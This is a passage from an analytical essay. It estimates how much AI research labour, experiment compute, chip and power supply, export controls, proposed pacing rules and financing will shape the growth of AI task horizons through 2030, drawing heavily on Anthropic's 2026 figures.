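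Unreleased models affect the result considerably. Mowshowitz notes that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above its Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump could have a cause that will not recur. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, quotes Anthropic, which had interviewed the people responsible, as saying that the gains it could identify were ["confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance"]. Anthropic's late shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, suggested earlier as the cause of the acceleration, would also be a cause that does not recur.

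*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names increased training compute as another likely factor. This would fit METR's finding if the increase only kept pace with the old trend.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI did double the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

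Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half the growth of effective compute. If that growth doubles and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the uplift needed by now at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve times.

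With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, which looks like a small allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and *λ* at 1, a full year of algorithmic progress at even twice the old pace would require an uplift of more than 50. AI's contribution may have started well into the year, research may yield more progress than 0.95 implies, or something other than labour may have produced a good part of the progress.

Few studies have measured AI uplift directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not measure the uplift over working without AI. About four successive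 gains of that size would be needed for a tenfold speed-up.

Others are more doubtful about large uplifts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Read strictly, the claim means that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls such a gain very unlikely.

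### Whether experiment compute grew too

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a candidate for the missing contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*^0.55 · *E*^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They then have *K* times as many ideas to test, so each unit of experiment compute is worth more. If the price of compute stays the same, the company does best by raising experiment compute *K*-fold too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 · *K*^0.45 = *K*, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a log scale. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion gives 44% for AI's direct contribution and 36% for the extra compute, with the remaining 20% due to neither.

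If the extra compute was worth buying only because of AI, it is fair to credit AI with the gains from that compute too, and METR may have reasoned this way. But a forecast about scarce compute needs to separate those gains from what AI achieves without the extra compute. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and experiment compute rises to match, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, they improve only 1.7 times as fast.

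Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists the objections that Tadepalli considers. The most important is that compute gets more expensive as a company uses more of it, because it must buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. The company would then add less compute, and labour's share would be higher. But for labour's share to reach 80%, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute. Another objection is that Anthropic might have been slow to move its compute. It would then have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that thinks about compute constantly.

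The exponents could be wrong as well. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company gets the most from its budget by spending on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labour's exponent is below 0.55 and that AI's direct share is smaller still.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had reason to increase its experiment compute, but the spending data leave some doubt that it could have made the full increase. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If experiment compute had also been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow tenfold to end the year at 2.5 times its trend. If experiments started with half of Anthropic's compute and the total grew fourfold, they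 would have needed more than all of it by the end of the year. If they started with a fifth, they would have ended with half, which is possible but would have left much less for customers. A partial increase therefore seems more likely, and it would put AI's direct share between 44% and 80%.

Anthropic could settle this by publishing its compute allocation for several dates, with experiments separate from training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. But a snapshot from one date cannot show whether experiment compute grew faster than before. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

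### Evidence from a period of growing compute

Davidson takes the METR report as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, which holds that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. The report does not test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson therefore changed position only slightly on whether labour can substitute for compute, and still considers later bottlenecks very plausible.

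A more basic limit of this evidence is that Anthropic's compute kept growing quickly throughout the period, so the acceleration doesn't show what AI researchers can do without that growth. METR's failure to find a bottleneck over the next 12 months has the same limit if Anthropic expects its compute to keep growing in those months.

Davidson became much more confident that better models supply more research labour, but on Cotra's numbers the link is still too weak for software-only acceleration. Labour rose at most tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while capabilities advanced by two years of progress at the old rate. If algorithms used to improve 3.5× a year and training compute grew 4.5×, two years of progress is about eight doublings of effective compute. Each of these brought about 0.4 doublings of labour, whereas software-only acceleration requires 2.1 by the earlier calculation. The gap could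 close quickly if uplift rises steeply once AI can do the last tasks that still need people. Davidson also suspects that research yields more progress than older estimates implied.

Algorithms that help only at large scale would be a separate obstacle, because AI researchers, however capable, would find fewer of them if training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such algorithms may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and better data for most software progress. It also notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

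Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier without the largest training runs, which is some evidence against a strong dependence on scale. But the company's researchers had larger models to learn from, which they would not have had if compute had stopped growing years earlier.

### Horizon growth with less new compute

The table shows how many times the horizon would double per year in a slowdown under each view. It uses the proportional model's parameters, an elasticity of 0.454 and a *λ*/*β* of 0.95, with Tadepalli's exponents for the Cobb-Douglas case. It also assumes that effective research labour grows tenfold every year, which is generous. In the last row, labour has become so plentiful that it accounts for nearly all progress in algorithms.

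| View | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is a hard limit | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy substitution | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Horizons currently double about 3.3 times a year, faster than any of these figures, so the proportional changes are more useful than the absolute rates. Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 50% if compute is a hard limit, 31% in the Cobb-Douglas case and 19% with easy substitution. Growth slows even with easy substitution because larger training runs lengthen horizons directly, regardless of the amount of research labour.

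AI researchers could make up the whole loss by improving algorithms even faster. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour would have to grow another 6.6 times faster, or 66-fold a year. If labour grew only threefold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 39%.

These figures assume that labour grows independently of compute, so they overstate how much AI research systems could offset slower growth in compute. These systems also run on chips, and they already use a growing share of OpenAI's research compute. With fewer new chips, more of the growth in labour would have to come from better models, but models would also be improving more slowly.

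On Davidson's view, AI research would soften a slowdown most in its first years. With a *ρ* of −0.2 and ten times as much labour as at the start, a 1% increase in experiment compute raises research effort by 0.6%, not far from the Cobb-Douglas case. With 1,000 times as much labour relative to compute, the same increase raises it by 0.8%, and the first row of the table becomes a better guide. If labour grew tenfold a year and compute twofold, the ratio of labour to compute would rise from 1 to 1,000 in a little over four years.

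Another rough estimate uses METR's and Tadepalli's figures for AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration, which are 80% and 44%. Suppose a slowdown halved all progress except AI's part of the acceleration. The index would then rise 31% more slowly than now using METR's figure, and 40% more slowly using Tadepalli's. Anthropic's models would still improve faster than they did before October 2025, by 31% and 15% respectively.

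## How long the supply of compute can keep growing

If compute growth slowed, having plenty of AI researchers would reduce the effect on time horizons, but horizons would still grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Whether compute growth slows before 2030 depends on its sources, some of which will run out much sooner than others.

### The factors behind training compute

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

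training compute = spending per year × computation per dollar × share given to the run × length of the run in years

| Factor | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.2× | None fixed, but investors have to keep paying |
| Computation per dollar | 1.35× | None fixed |
| Share given to the run | 1.2× | 100%, and about half in practice |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | About 9 months |
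| Training compute | 5× | |

This breakdown is rough because the spending figure covers only OpenAI, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The 1.2× for the training share is whatever remains of the 5× annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, so it also includes changes such as less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations.

Only spending and the amount of compute each dollar buys can grow indefinitely. If training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to 3.6×. If the share of compute used for training also stops rising, growth falls to 3×. The rate then depends on how fast spending grows. Training compute doubles each year if spending grows 1.5× a year, but grows only 1.35× a year if spending stays constant and chips keep getting cheaper.

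Training run length is the closest to its limit. A run can be too long because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate of *g* a year and the run must finish by a fixed date, a run of length *T* yields effective compute proportional to *T* · e^(−*gT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve 3× a year and computation per dollar improves 1.35×, *g* is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

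The ceiling may be lower than that, because faster algorithmic progress favors shorter training runs. If the elasticity is constant, algorithms would have to improve about 16× a year to produce METR's 131-day doubling time. The best length for a run would then be just under four months, but according to Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs should already last more than seven months.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, though the rates in the table imply only a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer, time horizons would grow only slightly more slowly. At the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, the 1.4× a year that longer runs add to training compute produces about 0.2 doublings of the horizon a year, compared with a current total of about 3.3. Developers could also compensate by using more chips per run,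 if they built clusters faster or spread each run over several sites.

The training share can rise for somewhat longer. If the other factors increased training compute by 3× a year, the share would have to grow by about 1.7× a year to keep training compute growing 5×. A developer that starts at 10% would reach 50% after a little over three years, and one that starts at 20% would reach it in less than two. Above 50%, the loss of experiments would outweigh the benefit of a larger training run.

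### The lead-time argument

Spending has no fixed limit, but larger investments take longer to turn into working chips. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that these delays would soon slow the growth of compute.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand compute in steps of perhaps tenfold, deploying the resulting models after each step and looking at the returns before deciding whether to continue. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would pay off. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

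Each step also takes longer than the one before, because larger investments run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
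| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence about returns and postpone the next increase.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they put the date at around 2035.

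A five-year delay is more than longer lead times alone would cause. A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion, so lead time would grow by 1.8 years. If developers could order each cluster before seeing the results of the last one, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive about two years late. The delay reaches five years if each 2.2× step has to wait for the results of the previous step, because the extra waits add up. Growth in the value of compute then slows from 2.2× a year to about 1.5× by the time the stock has grown tenfold.

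Edelman and Ho were unsure how large the effect would be. Investors might not need to wait for deployment if benchmarks or scaling laws could predict economic returns. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. A government could speed up a project by spending heavily upfront, and robots might eventually make construction faster. Edelman and Ho thought lead times might grow by as little as four months per tenfold step, which would reduce the accumulated delay from five years to about a year and a half. On the other hand, they left out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough construction and factory workers.

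### Evidence from 2026

The slowdown had not reached the leading developers by 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, whereas growth in its spending should have fallen to about 1.8× a year if extra waiting had begun to accumulate in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and that forecasts of its power capacity implied similar growth in 2026.

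Construction has also been faster than the table implies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to become the world's largest data centre by computing power in January 2028.

That forecast comes from a list of record-holding sites, whose computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3× a year. The list measures each site in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The record rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to an expected 1.1 million in July 2026. The next planned records are 2 million in October 2027 and then 3.7 million at Hyperion. These plans imply a doubling roughly every ten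 months, whereas the earlier trend would give about 6.5 million by the time Hyperion reaches 3.7 million. This is only a weak sign of a slowdown, since the list dates from June 2026 and a developer that builds as fast as xAI could still open a larger site in 2027.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the top developers' compute. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may simply reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

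Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock of AI computing power had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so 2.5× is a better guide to the next few years. That rate is slightly above the 2.25× a year that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025, with 1.35× coming from more efficient chips and 1.65× from higher production.

The top developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and adding the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still left the total below half. Developers can rent chips that others were using without waiting for new factories. This may explain why long lead times have had so little effect so far, and it suggests that the slowdown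 has only been delayed.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* illustrates how long developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total. If two developers have 20% of the total, and their compute grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×, they reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. If the total grows only 2.5× a year, they reach 80% in three years, or around the end of 2028 counting from the end of 2025. Their growth would probably slow before then, because the remaining users would bid up the price of chips and other frontier developers also want more chips.

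Once the top developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If its growth slowed from 4× a year to 2.5×, that would be a drop of about a third on a log scale, and under the proportional rule horizon growth would slow by the same fraction. To keep their compute growing 4× a year, developers would need worldwide investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Even if investment stayed flat, compute growth would not stop abruptly, because new chips would still add to the existing stock for years and would be more efficient than the old ones.

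### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would allow training compute to keep growing about 4× a year, its rate at the time, until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by then. This is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, roughly the same jump in scale as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
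|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is a limit because a model processes its data in successive batches, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Larger batches help only up to a point. The study projected that power would become the first bottleneck, followed by chip production.

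It estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic would halve it, and training for three times as long would cut it by a further factor of three. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. The saving from longer training depends on the run lasting about seven months. If faster algorithmic progress makes four months the best length, the same run would need about 10 GW.

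Power supply has grown faster than the study assumed. The study started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW in the United States by 2030. By mid-2026, AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW in November. The record for a single site has been doubling every ten months, and at that pace the largest site would reach 6 GW around the end of 2028 and 10 GW by mid-2029.

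Chip supply also looks sufficient. The study's central estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for training in 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million for all purposes by the end of 2025. Even if growth in that total slowed from 2.5× in 2026 to 1.5× a year after that, it would reach around 250 million by the end of 2030. The 100 million would then be 40% of the world's supply, which is a lot for one developer but possible for a leader that keeps gaining share.

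It has become harder to assess whether data will be a constraint. The estimate covers text, images, audio and video for pretraining, but not suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP still looks physically possible by 2030, but it is less clear whether anyone will attempt one. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Training compute would have to grow about 3.3× a year from that level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. Yet Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Local resistance could also limit construction. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a growing backlash against AI data centres around the November 2026 US elections. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic named chip factories, electricity grids and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits on AI progress.

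### Chip controls

Governments can also restrict compute. The United States has long limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from those chips.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects its major releases to be a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release improved its models as much as before, Moonshot's progress would be half as fast or slower.

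Under the proportional rule, with an elasticity of 0.454 and a *λ*/*β* of 0.95, halving a developer's research compute eventually shortens its horizon by about 0.9 doublings. If compute then resumes its earlier growth, this is a one-time setback. It equals a little over three months of progress when horizons double every 3.6 months, and about six months when they double every seven. For a six-month delay, Moonshot would therefore have to lose between half and three quarters of its research compute. That seems possible for a company that relies heavily on overseas chips. But for every later interval to be twice as long, Moonshot's compute would, under the rule, also have to grow more slowly from then on.

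Unnamed sources expect this slowdown, but it has not yet been observed. Besides losing chips, Chinese developers face new safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic that make distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, harder. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the newspaper's sources attributes part of the delay to these safeguards and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

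The progress that Chinese companies made with fewer chips is weaker evidence than it seems that horizons can grow without more compute, because distillation draws on another company's compute. Z.AI's response to the shortage is better evidence. It released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets the model match others about three to four times larger. If that claim is right, scarcity can push developers towards algorithms that need less scale, as Cunningham and colleagues suggested.

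Rhodium Group estimates how far controls could raise the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement would raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17 if China's own chip production grew slowly, or 5 if it grew quickly. The increase from 6 to 12 would halve Chinese developers' compute relative to that of American developers, which under the proportional rule would put them another three to six months behind.

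Export controls have not been strict so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not much less than the 1.9 GW that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The historical record has no example of research continuing after a large cut in compute, but Chinese developers could provide one in 2027 if enforcement improves. The simultaneous crackdown on distillation would make the result harder to interpret.

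### Proposals to pace the frontier

Some people in the industry want to slow the leading American developers too. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), supported limiting the rate of progress but not halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

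According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay makes them about a quarter shorter at any given date than they would have been without it. Some of that loss is temporary, because more chips will have arrived by the time the run starts.

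Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer released a frontier model every four months and needed each model to begin work on the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to six or seven months and slow progress by 33–43%. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

These limits restrict AI research labour but not the supply of chips. They would be most effective if AI systems were driving progress, in which case a cap on compute would do little. The reverse would be true if compute were the bottleneck. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, consider rules on how developers divide their compute and a cap on the capability of the models they use to automate research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would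 mean in practice.

The effect of a compute cap on time horizons would depend heavily on what it limits. A cap on the size of training runs would remove the roughly half of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to training compute, but developers could use the spare chips for experiments and improve their algorithms faster. A cap on total research compute would prevent this, but regulators would have to distinguish research from serving customers, which uses the same chips.

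## Whether investment can keep growing

Someone has to pay for chips and power, even where both are available and no law limits their use. That funding depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it can disappear much faster than a power station or a chip factory.

### Current spending, extended to 2030

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's has grown about 3× a year.

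Large technology companies own much of the hardware. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024, which is growth of 1.7× a year. Early comments from the companies suggest that spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely.

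The table extends these trends for four years, assuming world output grows 5% a year in dollar terms, from $120 trillion in 2026 to $146 trillion in 2030.

| | 2026 level, per year | Growth per year | 2030 level | Share of world output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | $40 billion | 4× | $10 trillion | 7% |
| The same, at OpenAI's growth rate | $40 billion | 3× | $3.2 trillion | 2% |
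| Capital expenditure of the four companies | $730 billion | 1.7× | $6.1 trillion | 4% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $105 billion | 3× | $8.5 trillion | 6% |

The projections in the first and third rows can't both come true, because Anthropic's spending would overtake the four companies' combined investment around the start of 2030, and Anthropic is only one of their customers. The last row starts from an August estimate by You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. They point out that six years of tripling would bring the two developers' revenue to roughly the size of today's world economy. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but use it to argue that within six years either growth slows or AI reshapes the economy.

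Anthropic's signed contracts imply much slower growth than its past spending does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall due in the year to September 2027. That matches growth of 2.4× a year, while growth of 4× would require about $102 billion. Commitments through the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, which matches growth of about 1.5× a year in compute spending, while the 4× trend would require $12 trillion. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, so 1.5× is closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

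### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue now covers its compute bill. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55% of its revenue, according to the stock market listing prospectus cited in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). In the third quarter, the share was a little under 60%.

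The company has also sold shares on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic (2026) put its proceeds from the November listing at $91.6 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same time. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Parekh expects OpenAI to list its shares in 2027.

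Even so, share sales can't support the 4× trend for long. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing and the private sale brought the total to about $264 billion before fees. If compute spending kept growing 4× a year, revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, and the company had no other costs, the money would run out in the third quarter of 2028. If revenue doubled every year instead, the money would last only one quarter longer. Unless revenue grows nearly as fast as compute spending, the spending will have to slow down.

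Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money so far. Before its listing, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). One reason is that other companies build its data centres, borrowing against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

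Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of this debt. About $15 billion pays for five data centres, with Google promising to cover part of the loss if the company renting them stops paying. Another $34.5 billion buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom guarantees most of this second loan:

| Part of the chip loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
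|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2, repaid first | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders without a guarantee charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in the A2 group, partly because they are also repaid later. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Its best evidence is that lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

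Cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Critics call such deals circular, but Amazon's money covers at most a third of these purchases, so the rest has to come from customers or other investors.

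### Which source would tighten first

The cloud companies have already used up most of their spare cash. According to Fitzgerald, their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising capital expenditure from $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their remaining free cash flow. They can borrow cheaply, and Amazon told investors "We can fund this plan", but their investment will now depend more on lenders and future profits.

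Debt secured on a developer's promise to pay looks more fragile. Lenders earn the same interest however well AI does but lose money if AI does badly, so they have more reason than shareholders to withdraw early. The guarantees will also be hard to expand. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt for chips alone, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion to cover the same share as in that deal.

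A credit squeeze in 2027 would mostly affect compute planned for later years. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to termination rights or depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027.

Some of the current supply could disappear sooner. Short-term contracts provided $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter, about half the total. Two agreements with SpaceX will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

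These sources would probably become harder to draw on at the same time, because the same companies are often Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and guarantors. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, Google would lose money on its shares in the company and its cloud sales, and might also have to honour its guarantees.

### The loop between horizons and spending

Developers justify their spending with an argument that runs in a circle:

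1. Longer horizons make agents more valuable to customers.
2. Developers collect part of that value as revenue.
3. Revenue, and the expectation of more, pays for compute.
4. More compute lengthens horizons.

The best evidence for the first premise is the surge in Anthropic's revenue after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Coding agents may have reached a critical threshold around then (You and Bye). Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the next three months.

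Competition weakens the second premise because it passes some of the value on to customers as lower prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

How developers use their compute matters for the third premise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Most of its compute spending went to research. A developer that needed to save money could cut research without immediately losing customers, so a revenue shortfall would first reduce the research compute that lengthens horizons.

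### What a task twice as long is worth

One objection to the loop is that human wages limit what an agent can earn. A task that takes an engineer twice as long costs twice as much in wages, so doubling the horizon would only double the value of a task. That increase could not justify more than doubling the spending.

Doubling the length of a task can more than double the value of giving it to an agent, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. If that takes half an hour whatever the task's length, then at $120 an hour the agent saves $60 of an engineer's time on a one-hour task, $180 on a two-hour task and $420 on a four-hour task. The value triples with the first doubling and rises 2.3-fold with the second. With longer tasks, each doubling in length comes closer to just doubling the value, as it would for tasks of any length if explaining and checking took a fixed share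 of the work.

An agent with a longer horizon is also more reliable on short tasks. On METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon from two hours to four raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 65% to 77%. This improvement can be worth a lot to a customer who has to check every result.

There is also reason to expect less than a doubling, because the total value of agents depends on how much work exists at each task length. If the hours people work were spread evenly over tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on, each doubling of the horizon would add the same number of hours of work that agents could do. Total value would then rise by a constant amount with each doubling, so its growth rate would fall.

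Actual revenue has grown slightly more slowly than horizons. The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue (from You and Bye) with the horizon doubling times that ryan_greenblatt estimated for 2024 and 2025 and that Kinniment and colleagues measured in 2026.

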